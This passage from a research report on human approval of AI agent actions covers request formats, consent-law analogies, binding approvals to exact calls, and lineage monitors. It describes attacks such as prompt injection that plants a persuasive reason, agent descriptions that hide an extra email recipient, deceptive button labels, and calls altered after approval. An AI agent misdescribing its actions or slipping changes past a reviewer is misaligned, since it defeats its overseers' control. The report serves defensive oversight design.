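| Undo | Green, yellow or red signal | Undo procedure; "irreversible" marker | None | Sets the level of review, but no field |
| Source of the instruction | Partly, in earlier steps | None | None | Partly, in the execution history |
| Unknown or unchecked facts | None | None | None | None |
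| Alternatives | "Modify" button | None | Labelled options for each item | None |
| Refusal or silence | What happens without an answer | Expiry deadline | Consequence of not accepting; unanswered items stay undecided | Second reviewer or safe default |
| Duration and coverage | None | Deadline; one card | One version of the questions | None |
| Agent's reason or recommendation | Reason, in a panel that opens | Reason, up to a fixed length | Both | Reason |

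All four designs have a place for the agent's reasoning, but none has one for the user's restriction or for unchecked facts. Adding both would fill the most serious gap, because they are what a reviewer most needs when the agent has misunderstood the task. Bernstein's digest is useful for proving later which details a person approved, but a reviewer cannot read a table's name from it.

None of these design proposals comes with a study of whether it improves reviewers' decisions. The closest evidence is an anecdote in *The Decision Packet*. Its author received a page of 15 decisions with working buttons and marked recommendations, but made none of them because the text was full of internal test codes and jargon. After the page was rewritten in plain language, he decided all 15 in one pass. This is one person using his own tool, and the anecdote doesn't show whether his decisions were good.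 It does show that a request can have every field filled in and still be useless to a reviewer who can't follow the wording.

### Which risks to include

Almost any action could go wrong in dozens of ways, and a request that listed them all would be as hard to use as a log. The same problem arises in medical consent law, because a doctor can't describe everything that might happen in an operation.

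The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who was diabetic, had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk because she believed patients who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section. The baby was injured. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position" would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

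The court rejected the older approach, under which judges had mostly considered whether a doctor's silence matched accepted professional practice. Designers who applied the court's test to agents would ask what matters to the user, rather than what developers usually put in a prompt. The same deletion could carry different material risks for a student clearing test data and a clinic clearing patient records.

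The court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, since that also depends on the nature of the harm, the person's life and the alternatives. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, gives a more practical rule in guidance that the court cited. Doctors must mention a serious outcome even if the risk is very small, and less serious complications if they are frequent. A request to change a database could follow the same rule by mentioning a small chance of permanent data loss and a likely hour of slow service, but not a small chance of slow service.

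How the request describes a risk also matters. The lower courts asked how Mrs Montgomery would have reacted to the small risk of a grave injury to her baby, such as the risk of about 1 in 500 of damage to the nerves of the arm. The Supreme Court said they should have asked about the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which was far more likely and was an emergency for the mother too. An agent could make the same error in a request by giving the tiny chance that a software update destroys data and omitting the much larger chance that it takes the shop offline during a sale.

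Materiality is a wider standard than decision sufficiency, which requires only the facts that would change the decision. The court asked separately whether the doctor should have disclosed the risk and whether Mrs Montgomery would then have chosen differently. Software can't predict which facts would change a particular reviewer's answer, so materiality is the safer standard for writing a request, though it makes requests longer. The court considered the objection that doctors lack time for such conversations, and answered that the duty would require hurried doctors to pause. That answer is less convincing for an agent that asks its user 50 questions a day.

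The rule for alternative treatments is narrower. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who thinks of ten possible treatments and considers four reasonable. The doctor has to discuss only those four, plus no treatment if that is also reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six. One of the court's reasons was to avoid bombarding patients with information.

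This rule is harder to apply to agents. A doctor's shortlist of options is backed by a profession, but an agent's may be backed only by the model that proposed the action. A sensible minimum is to always include the most cautious workable option, such as waiting, doing a small part first or choosing a reversible version.

### How well short medical formats work

Medical researchers have also tested short formats on readers. The drug facts box is a one-page table that lists a drug's benefits and harms side by side, with numbers. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* cites randomised trials in which people given the box understood more and made better-informed choices than people given standard information, though one of the paper's authors helped develop the box. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* is more cautious, reporting that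 the writers of a German guideline found only two small trials and made no clear recommendation.

The largest test is *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020), in which 2,305 people in the UK read the same medical facts in either a fact box or prose. The fact box improved comprehension by a modest 0.39 standard deviations and recall after about six weeks by 0.12. It made no difference to which treatment people would recommend, how informed they felt or how much they trusted the information. Neither treatment was clearly right, so there was no reason for choices to shift in one direction. Still, evidence that reviewers understand a request better doesn't establish that they will refuse more harmful actions.

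*Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) tested separately how shortening a document and adding numbers to it affect readers' understanding. In the study, 311 people received one of three documents about mifepristone, a drug for abortion and miscarriage: the manufacturer's long leaflet, a one-page sheet in a format proposed by the US regulator, or the same sheet with numbers for benefits and risks. The one-page sheet was easier to read than the leaflet, but its readers understood no more, answering 5.4 of 7 questions correctly compared with 5.5 for the leaflet. All three documents contained the answers, but adding the numbers raised the score to 6.3 without making the sheet harder to read.

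The participants were paid volunteers making hypothetical choices. An action log can seldom provide probabilities, as drug trials do, but it can usually provide counts, such as the number of records, recipients or dollars.

Extra explanation can reduce comprehension. Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, tested a handout for a fictitious drug on 1,119 adults with rheumatoid arthritis and related conditions. Adding text that explained the warnings and side effects, without numbers, lowered comprehension of the side effects. An extra sentence in an approval request can therefore do harm even if it is true and relevant.

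SBAR (Situation, Background, Assessment and Recommendation) is the medical format most like an approval request. Hospital staff use it to hand over patients, giving the four parts in that order. The evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini, 2025) reviews 29 studies of a version that begins with an introduction, and describes its outcomes as still uncertain. *Effect of mind mapping combined with the SBAR shift turnover model* reports shorter handovers with fewer defects in one cardiology unit, but the unit also used mind maps, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

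*Daily handover in surgery* reviews handover methods in general and includes 16 studies of patient outcomes. Eleven of these provided only level V evidence, which is near the bottom of the usual scale. Four studies found shorter hospital stays, but all four combined a handover tool with a standard procedure for using it. A template for agents may likewise do little unless something makes reviewers use it properly.

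### The agent's reason and recommendation

An agent's reason for an action can reveal a misunderstanding that the action alone doesn't. "Delete 14 files" might look fine, but "delete 14 files because they have the same names as files in another folder" shows that the agent hasn't compared their contents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of respondents said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps to understand its work.

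A recommendation can also help, especially when the agent knows more than the reviewer about the technical options. In consent law, the guidance that the UK Supreme Court cited lets doctors recommend a treatment but not pressure the patient to accept it. Mrs Montgomery's doctor could have recommended a vaginal birth and explained why, as long as she made sure that her patient knew the case for each option.

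But both come from the system whose judgement the reviewer is supposed to check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* warns that an attacker who can't change the facts of an action may instead manipulate the agent's judgement of whether it is legitimate. The agent would then pass the attacker's argument to the reviewer as its own reason. In the auditor's case, that argument might be "the auditor needs the rows to verify the totals", which is persuasive enough to make a careful reviewer doubt the restriction. Roitman warns that users trust automated systems too much, particularly when the output sounds confident. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skim or skip the reasoning.

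Designers have tried to give reviewers context without pressuring them. *The Decision Packet* marks the recommended option but never selects it in advance, so that reviewers don't mistake a suggestion for a decision. The interface by Hossain and colleagues describes what an action will do and lets the reviewer judge whether it breaks the restriction. Their study didn't test the effect of showing the agent's reason, so the case for including it rests on argument.

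On balance, a one-sentence reason is worth including if the request labels it as the agent's and puts it after the recorded facts. A recommendation helps most when the options differ technically and least when the choice depends on what the user wants or knows.

### A request to delete a customer database

Suppose the owner of a small company tells an agent, "Cut our hosting bill. Don't touch anything finance still uses." The agent finds an old database and asks for permission to delete it. A poor request might look like this:

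> **Clean up unused resources**
> Delete the old customer database? It has been inactive since 2020 and is adding to your costs.
> Approve (recommended) / Deny

A good one would be longer:

> **Delete the database `customers_2019` from the live server?**
> Your instruction: "Cut our hosting bill. Don't touch anything finance still uses."
> Effect: removes 41,200 customer records, including invoices from 2015 to 2019. Saves $310 a month.
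> Recent use: an account belonging to the finance team read it on 30 September.
> Undo: the hosting company keeps a backup for 30 days after deletion. Nobody has tested restoring it.
> Source: the agent chose this step. You did not ask for it specifically.
> Not checked: whether tax law or a contract requires you to keep the invoices.
> Alternative: move it to archive storage, which saves $270 a month. Finance could still open it, with a delay of several hours.
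> If you refuse or don't answer: the database stays, and the agent looks for other savings.
> This approval covers one deletion and expires at 6 pm today.
> Agent's reason: no program has written to this database since 2020.
> Delete / Archive / Keep / Keep, and don't propose deleting customer data again

The poor request is titled "Clean up unused resources", but whether the resources are unused is what the owner has to decide. The good request's title names the database and the server, so the owner can't confuse the database with a test copy or another old database.

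The request must show the quoted instruction and the line about recent use together, because the owner's restriction depends on whether finance still uses the database, and somebody in finance opened it recently. The agent can't tell whether that was routine work or a single accidental click, but the owner may know, or can ask. The good request makes no recommendation because the agent lacks this deciding fact.

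The poor request distorts the agent's reason by calling the database "inactive since 2020". The log shows that no program has written to the database since then, but people have still been reading it. The good request states that no program has written to it since 2020, labels this as the agent's claim and puts it below the record of recent use, so the owner can see that it proves little.

The phrase "adding to your costs" gives no amount, so the owner can't judge whether the saving is worth any risk. With the figures, the owner can see that archiving would save $270 of the possible $310 and keep the records. The poor request doesn't mention archiving, and its two buttons would make the owner choose between losing the data and saving nothing.

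The poor request omits any information about recovery, so one owner could assume that a backup exists and another that the loss is permanent. A backup does exist, but it lasts only 30 days and may not work. If finance needs the database once a quarter, they could discover the loss after the backup has expired.

The line about tax law and contracts discloses a material risk under the test in *Montgomery*, because a reasonable business owner would want to know about a possible duty to keep invoices. The good request states that nobody has checked whether such a duty exists, which gives the owner a reason to ask an accountant before choosing "Delete". The line about the source matters because an owner who remembers asking for a lower bill might otherwise assume that the deletion was part of the plan.

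The remaining differences concern what each answer will do. The owner can wait for the accountant's reply before answering the good request, because the database stays in place if the owner doesn't answer. After 6 pm, the agent would have to ask again. A yes covers only one deletion, so the agent can't treat it as permission to remove other old databases. "Deny" in the poor request leaves the agent free to propose deleting the tables one by one, while the last button in the good request rules that out.

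## Showing the action that will actually run

The longer request to delete a customer database protects the owner only if the database it names, `customers_2019`, is the one the software will delete. If the agent wrote the line naming the database, the owner is trusting the agent about what the request is supposed to check. Even an accurate line becomes false if the call changes after the owner answers.

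Binding is a technical guarantee that the action the reviewer saw is the one that runs. The software must build the approval request from the pending call and then run only that call. Binding covers only the contents of the call, so commands that trigger further effects need additional measures.

### Where a request gets its facts

Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and this text can cause an approval request to misdescribe the action. A description can also be wrong without an attacker, because the model misread the task or a web designer gave a button a vague label. The pending call avoids this problem because it is what the software will execute. An email will go to the address in the call, even if the agent's description of that address is wrong.

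*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares three ways of asking a user for approval. The agent can ask in its own chat window and wait for the user to type yes. It can send a request it wrote to the user's phone, which makes the answer harder to fake, but the user is still approving the agent's description. Or separate software that the agent can't reach can build the request from the call.

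In the main example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user has asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent's call also copies the email to an outside address, but the description of the call doesn't mention this. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models, which all approved the call when they saw the description and all refused when they instead saw a card that was built from the call and named both recipients in its title.

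Across all 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. For the 11 harmless requests, the refusal rate was zero with the description and 16% with the card. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholders instead of real reports and messages. The models objected to a placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the rate would have been 2%. Still, an accurate card gives reviewers more to object to, so it has to show content in a form they recognize.

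The results apply directly to the products that already use models to answer approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test people, so the results aren't evidence about them.

They also measured what happens when the agent's explanation stays on the card in a box marked as untrusted. For a simulated reviewer who believes the agent whenever its text is visible, attacks in which the agent lied about its action succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card cut this to 5%. The 15 language models decided from the facts on the card, and removing the explanation changed at most 2 of each model's 34 decisions. People probably fall somewhere between the simulated reviewer and the models, which is a reason to keep the agent's explanation short and put it last.

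### The Verifiable Action Card, part by part

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a browser that an agent operates. Such a browser is often logged in to the user's accounts, so clicking a button can send money or delete data. An ordinary approval request repeats the button's label, which the website's owner chose. The request will therefore read "Save draft" if the button has that label, even if clicking it submits a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger.

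The card's software ignores the label. Just before the browser submits a form, the software reads the form's destination, the recipient, the amount and the name of any file to upload. It also determines from the form's structure whether clicking will commit the user to something. In the example, the card shows a transfer of 5,000 to the stranger's address.

The software then checks where these values came from. It treats the user's typed instruction as trusted and everything on the page as untrusted. It marks an action as high-risk if the instruction doesn't mention the outside recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information and the browser is about to submit something. An email recipient counts as mentioned only if the instruction includes the address or its domain (the part after the @ sign), so a matching first name isn't enough.

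This check compares text, so it can't follow meaning. "Pay my landlord this month's rent" contains neither an account nor an amount, and a perfectly correct payment could trigger the warning. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge such errors and suggest tracking values from the page to the action instead. (Tracking data across several steps of a task is a harder problem, called lineage.)

The card appears in the browser's own window, outside the area that the web page controls, so the page can't restyle the card, hide part of it or add reassuring text. The page could do all of this to a similar-looking box displayed inside it.

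When the card opens, "Deny" is the most prominent button and is already selected, so a user who presses Enter out of habit refuses the action. The card also shows a warning banner for high-risk actions. When every value traces back to the user's instruction, the user can approve with a single tap.

Finally, the software checks the action again as it leaves the browser, because a web page can change after the card appears and before the browser submits the form. The software saves the approved recipient and amount and compares them with those in the outgoing request. If either differs by more than spacing or capital letters, the software stops the action and shows a new card. In another version, Irshad and colleagues also compare the type of action and its destination. Neither version compares the text of a message, so a message that changed after approval could still be sent.

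### What the 24 scenarios measured

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 locally hosted web pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks such as paying an authorized $20 bill. A server recorded what the browser submitted, so the agent's account of its work didn't affect the score. Two models attempted all 24 scenarios three times each, and three others attempted some of them once. The table combines 293 trials.

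| What happens before the browser submits a form | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval request | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Request based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card, without telling the model which text came from the page | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The card had little or no effect on legitimate work. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any request, a difference too small to mean much with so few trials. None of the failures with the card were caused by a refusal.

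The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewer was a fixed rule rather than a person. With the card, the rule refused every action that the software had marked as high-risk and approved everything else. The result therefore shows that the software flagged or stopped every attack and that its flags made no legitimate task fail. A program that automatically blocked flagged actions would have scored the same without the card.

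The comparison with ordinary requests has a related flaw, because the simulated reviewer follows a different rule in each condition. With ordinary requests, it refuses only if the text contains one of five words, such as "delete" or "pay", that the user's instruction didn't contain. With the card, it obeys a warning that ordinary requests don't have. The gap between 72% and 0% therefore reflects both accurate facts and a warning that the reviewer never ignores. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the accuracy of what the reviewer sees, on the grounds that both conditions have the same simulated human.

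The results are good evidence that software can recover the true recipient and amount from a web form. No one knows how often a busy person would notice those details. Irshad and colleagues make the same distinction and call for a study with real users.

### Locking the answer to one action

Many agents lack the check at execution. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and its tools. They could measure binding in eight, and in four of those, the call could still change after approval.

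Their own design, Agent Step-Up, closes this gap with a digest, a short code computed from the call. Changing anything in the call, even one digit of an amount, produces a different digest. The design works in four steps:

1. A gateway on a separate machine converts the agent's call into a standard form and saves it.
2. The gateway builds the card from the saved call.
3. If the user approves, a passkey on their phone signs the call's digest. (A passkey is a secret key that never leaves the device.)
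4. The gateway runs the saved call once. It never takes a new version from the agent.

An approval for a $48 refund therefore can't authorize one for $4,800, and a second refund requires a second approval. In simulated attacks that changed the action or reused an approval, designs that approved a whole session failed every time, while Agent Step-Up stopped every attack. This is expected, since nothing the agent sends after approval can alter the saved call. The checks take only a few milliseconds. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar gate, which confirms just before execution that the call, its protected details and its effects are all authorized for the same action.

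Kodathala and colleagues also proved the design's main guarantees with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols. The proofs assume that the person decides from the card's facts instead of the agent's explanation, and that the web page displaying the card shows the same action it requests a signature for. A real deployment might violate these assumptions. The second is necessary because a passkey signs a code without displaying what the code stands for, so the signature would still be valid if the page showed a different action.

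Showing the card on a phone made no measurable difference in the experiments. An equally accurate card on the agent's own computer performed the same in 137 of 140 comparisons, and an unrelated feature caused the differences in the other three. But none of the experiments involved tampering with the computer's display, which is what a phone would guard against. The phone's signature also lets an outsider verify later which action the user's device approved. None of the ten runtimes produces a record that allows this.

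### The same idea in payments

Banks in the European Union already have to tie each approval to a specific payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this "dynamic linking". For online payments covered by this rule, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes. The bank can accept each code only once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

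If a customer approves a €60 payment to a bookshop, the resulting code can't authorize €600, or €60 to anyone else. The rule doesn't specify how to achieve this. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has explained that the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device.

Dynamic linking has gaps that could matter more when agents make payments. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but it needn't reflect how the total is divided among them. A customer who approved €1,000 for two suppliers might have meant €900 for one and €100 for the other. Banks may also skip authentication for some payments, including those to payees on the customer's trusted list, later payments in a series with the same payee and amount, and online payments of up to €30, within limits on the number or total value of these small payments. An agent that makes many small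 purchases could use these exemptions far more often than a person would.

The EU is replacing the wider payment rules. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). When the law firm Dudkowiak described the remaining steps, the text still needed a second reading in the European Parliament, and publication was expected in the second half of the year. Most of the new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated would be in the first half of 2028. Until then, the 2018 regulation remains the relevant standard.

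A payee and an amount describe most payments well, but other actions have more details that matter. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only those two fields, even though the software bound the whole call, guaranteeing that it wouldn't change. A simulated reviewer that sometimes missed details let through 20% of attacks with this card and 6% with the full card. With an email, for example, the short card could omit an extra recipient or the message itself, so the reviewer would approve details they never saw.

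The most expensive example comes from cryptocurrency. Owners often keep their keys in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. Irshad and colleagues cite these devices as a forerunner of their card because they can show the real transaction even if the connected computer is compromised. But the owner has to be able to read what the device shows. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The web interface showed the signers a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of a wallet. The signatures were genuine and tied to that exact transaction, but the signers' devices displayed it as technical data that was hard to interpret.

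Clear signing addresses this by translating the data on the device's screen into a statement such as "Give this address control of your wallet". Someone has to write an accurate translation for each kind of transaction. Without one, the device can only show raw data or refuse to sign.

Purchases by agents pose a different problem because the buyer may be asleep when the agent finds the right product. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, uses signed mandates, which are digital statements of what the user has authorized. If the user is present, they can sign for specific goods at a specific price. Otherwise, they can sign limits in advance, such as the type of product and a maximum price. Kodathala and colleagues list the protocol among earlier designs that tie an approval to the details of a transaction.

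Signing for a basket is much like dynamic linking, except that it covers the goods as well as the money. Signing a set of limits gives a weaker guarantee. A mandate for "running shoes under $120" can prevent a $300 purchase, but it can't stop the agent from choosing a pair the user would have rejected. Only the user can judge whether the purchase was the right one, though the merchant and the bank can verify that it was within the limits.

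### Effects that a command doesn't name

Even if the software runs exactly the command on the screen, that command may start other programs. Zhang and colleagues recorded an example with Vite, a popular tool for building websites. A coding agent asked for permission to install the packages that one version of Vite depends on, using this command (shortened here):

`pnpm install --frozen-lockfile`

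The approval record named the command correctly and stated that it would start a program. After approval, the installer also ran a script that the project was set to run after every installation, and files in the project folder changed. The record didn't mention file changes. Nothing harmful happened in this case, but a malicious script would have left the same approval record, so no rule based on the record alone could have distinguished a malicious script from this one.

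Software can fill in the record in two ways before the command runs. It can add the usual effects of that kind of command. In the Vite case, this would have added the missing file changes, since installing packages usually changes files, but it would also have predicted network use, which didn't occur in that run. The software can instead read the project's own configuration files, which is more specific. In another case, two coding agents called a documentation tool, and the records omitted the tool's network use. A 123-byte configuration file showed that the tool was on a remote server.

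Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They counted a record as incomplete if it omitted any of the six categories of effect they tracked.

| Source of the records | Records | Incomplete: stated effects only | With the command's usual behaviour | With configuration files too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases built for the study | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
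| Control runs in five coding tools | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real public projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The totals in the last row are weak evidence of how often ordinary approvals are incomplete. The 40 control runs tested whether the recording method itself created gaps, and they contained none. The real projects had gaps in 10 of 11 runs, but Zhang and colleagues had chosen those projects because they contained files that can trigger further actions. The table does show that much of the missing information was available before anyone approved the command. Knowing the command's usual behaviour was enough to complete 23 of the 40 records, and configuration files completed four more.

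Zhang and colleagues made that comparison after the commands had run, so they also tested whether their software could predict effects in advance. They chose 18 workflows from 18 projects they hadn't used before and finalized the software's predictions before running anything. One workflow failed during setup. In the other 17, records based on the command alone omitted 10 effects, while those that included the predictions omitted 3. The predictions were exactly right for 13 of the 17 workflows, compared with 9 for the command alone.

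They call the result an effect-bound record. Before the decision, the software saves the command, its predicted effects, the files behind each prediction and the version of the rules that produced it. It then adds the decision. After the run, it can attach the observed effects for auditors, but it can't change the saved information that was available to the approver. A request built from such a record could include a line like "Also expected: changes to files, because `package.json` runs a script after installation".

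The policy they tested on these records would request another decision too often. It did so for 17 of the 18 workflows. In 9 of the 17 that ran, the command had no categories of effect beyond those that a record of the command alone would have listed. The software took about a tenth of a second in most tests, which is fast enough to run before each request. Zhang and colleagues also connected it to Claude Code for one request. The permission system received the predictions and then refused the command because there was no person to ask. This shows that the predictions can reach an existing product at the right moment, but nobody has tested whether they change what reviewers decide.

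The categories also don't distinguish a harmless `make clean` from a destructive one, since both change files. A useful request would have to name the files the command would change.

Running the command on staged files, as YoloFS does, can provide those names. It also shows the user the actual changes instead of a prediction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by YoloFS's developers, reports a test on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they remained staged for the user to accept or reject. Staging can't reverse the disclosure of a secret, so YoloFS stops and asks when a program tries to read a protected file.

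Prediction is more useful for actions that can't be tried out first. Zhang and colleagues propose confining each approved command to the effects listed in its record. If the prediction missed an effect, the command would stop partway, which is inconvenient but much safer than letting it do something nobody had approved.

### When an exact request is still a bad guide

An approval request that shows the exact command can be too hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user who asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error and stopped if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The script was accurate, but most people would have to trust it without understanding it. Its effect could be shown on one line with the old text and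 the new text. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits a file. A user who accepted without understanding the script might not realize that this allowed edits far beyond one word in one file.

The best approval request would therefore start with the action's effect in plain language and keep the exact call one click away. Software should generate that description from the call or from observed changes. If a model writes it, the reviewer is again relying on a description that may be wrong.

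A reviewer can also understand a request perfectly and still make a bad decision. An agent might ask to pay the right supplier the right amount for equipment the company doesn't need. Kodathala and colleagues say their design can't prevent such cases, and Irshad and colleagues describe a similar limit. If a fraudster persuades the user to type the fraudster's account number into the instruction, the card will trace that number to the user and may show no warning.

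In the auditor's case, binding would guarantee that `report.csv` goes to the approved address and nowhere else. The user would approve an exact request and still send the auditor raw invoice rows. Binding can't expose what Hossain and colleagues call a cumulative violation, because the call that sends the file doesn't show how the agent made the file.

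## Combining earlier steps into one stated consequence

The auditor's case is a cumulative violation, so a reviewer can refuse the send for the right reason only if something connects the send to the earlier step that put raw invoice rows in `report.csv`.

Steps that are each permitted can add up to a violation even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to answer a backlog of email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent is allowed to read both messages and to reply to Marco, but a reply written after reading both could give him the figures.

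Other cumulative violations are a matter of quantity. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the user had agreed to only a limited total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. When each action was checked against the task's purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that went over the limit reduced violations to 0 and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit, so the size of the problem depends on the agent.

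In tests of 20 open-source agent applications, 302 of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when an agent used more than one tool (cited in Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*).

### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which consists of a monitor that works out the combined effect of the agent's steps and an approval screen that shows it to the reviewer. They assume that an attacker can write the emails, documents and tool results that the agent reads, but can't change the user's restrictions, the recorder or the gate that runs approved actions.

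The recorder saves an event for every tool call, with the operation, its actual details, the files and people involved, the observed effects and references to earlier data. The monitor uses these events to maintain a lineage graph, which shows the earlier data and files each item came from. A link means that one item derives from another, that the agent copied an item somewhere, or that somebody gained access to an item.

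A simplified log for the invoice case might look like this:

| Event | What the recorder saves | Ancestry after the event |
|---|---|---|
| E01 | Agent opens the invoice workbook | Workbook: raw invoice rows |
| E02 | Agent opens the vendor's note | Note: text from outside the company |
| E03 | Agent selects rows from the workbook | Selection: raw invoice rows |
| E04 | Agent writes the selection to `report.csv` | `report.csv`: raw invoice rows |
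| Pending | Agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor | No change until the send runs |

The last column follows the ancestry rule. When the agent writes a new item *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the monitor requires that

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

Here *L*(*z*) is the ancestry of *z*, the set of sources it may contain data from. The new item's ancestry includes at least the ancestry of each of its inputs, so copying, renaming or compressing a file can't remove a source. If the agent had zipped `report.csv` as `totals.zip`, the ancestry of `totals.zip` would still include raw invoice rows.

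Before the agent sends the file, the monitor predicts that the auditor would receive data derived from raw invoice rows. It compares this with the restriction "summary totals only" and returns "violation". It can also return "allowed", or "unknown" if the lineage record is incomplete. With each verdict, it saves the numbers of the events and the part of the restriction that the verdict depends on.

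### Why ancestry alone would block the right report

The totals in the report that the user wanted are also calculated from raw invoice rows, so a rule that refused every file derived from raw rows would block that report. Hossain and colleagues therefore have the monitor check how the agent made the file against the restriction. A restriction to "summary totals only" allows the agent to add up rows but not to copy them.

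If a spreadsheet function added up the rows, the log shows this. If the language model read the rows and wrote the report, the log shows only that the model received rows and produced text. Software would then have to inspect the text to determine whether the rows were added up, or state that this is unknown.

Systems that track sensitivity without considering the operation can block a lot of useful work. The design by Schneider and colleagues gives a whole session the sensitivity of its most sensitive data. They tested it on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode, in which every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data, refused 79.2% of possible pairs of policies. A looser mode, which mainly stops sensitive data from leaving the organisation, refused 42.5%. These are shares of possible pairs, so the share of real tasks blocked could be much higher or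 lower.

Security researchers call this spread of restrictions label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates it in groups of agents that pass information to one another. Connecting agents directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them slowed the spread, but even an ideal arrangement couldn't prevent it. The paper concludes that systems also need declassification, a rule for deciding when a restriction no longer applies. For the auditor's report, the rule could be that a sum over all of a supplier's invoices no longer counts as raw rows.

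More precise tracking would also help. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source projects. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible influence on the output, yet the ancestry rule would attach all of them. The paper's tool uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each input, and learns from labelled examples which inputs the model used. When set to miss about 1% of the real influences, the tool removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones.

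The 1% figure holds on average for calls like those used to set the tool up. An attacker could look for unusual calls where the tool misses more. Removing an ancestor is therefore safer when it is used to reduce needless approval requests for low-risk actions than when it is used to approve an email full of customer data.

### Why "unknown" is a separate answer

Suppose the agent ran a script before it wrote `report.csv`, and the recorder couldn't see what the script did. The script might have added raw rows to a clean file, or it might have turned raw rows into totals. Treating the unseen step as safe would let the raw rows out in the first case, while treating it as a violation would block a file of totals in the second.

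Researchers who check running programs had the same problem before agents existed. *Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors (2022)* explains that they add truth values to separate an incomplete decision from a final one.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental feature that handles missing information differently. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and passes the labels along as the agent works. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public, so they look the same as results from a safe source. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

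Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that blocked both "violation" and "unknown" cases, which gives up part of the benefit of separating them. They suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer instead, and the request can then include what is unknown. For the script, it could include the line "The agent ran `merge.py` before writing this file. The log doesn't show which data the script used." The user may know what the script does, or can open the file.

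### Four principles for the approval screen

The ledger's screen follows four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** Quote the original restriction.
2. **Bind to the exact action.** Show the tool, file and recipient that the recorder captured, and check again if any of them changes.
3. **Compose the consequence.** Combine the pending action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement of what will happen.
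4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Link the statement to the events behind it and show any gaps.

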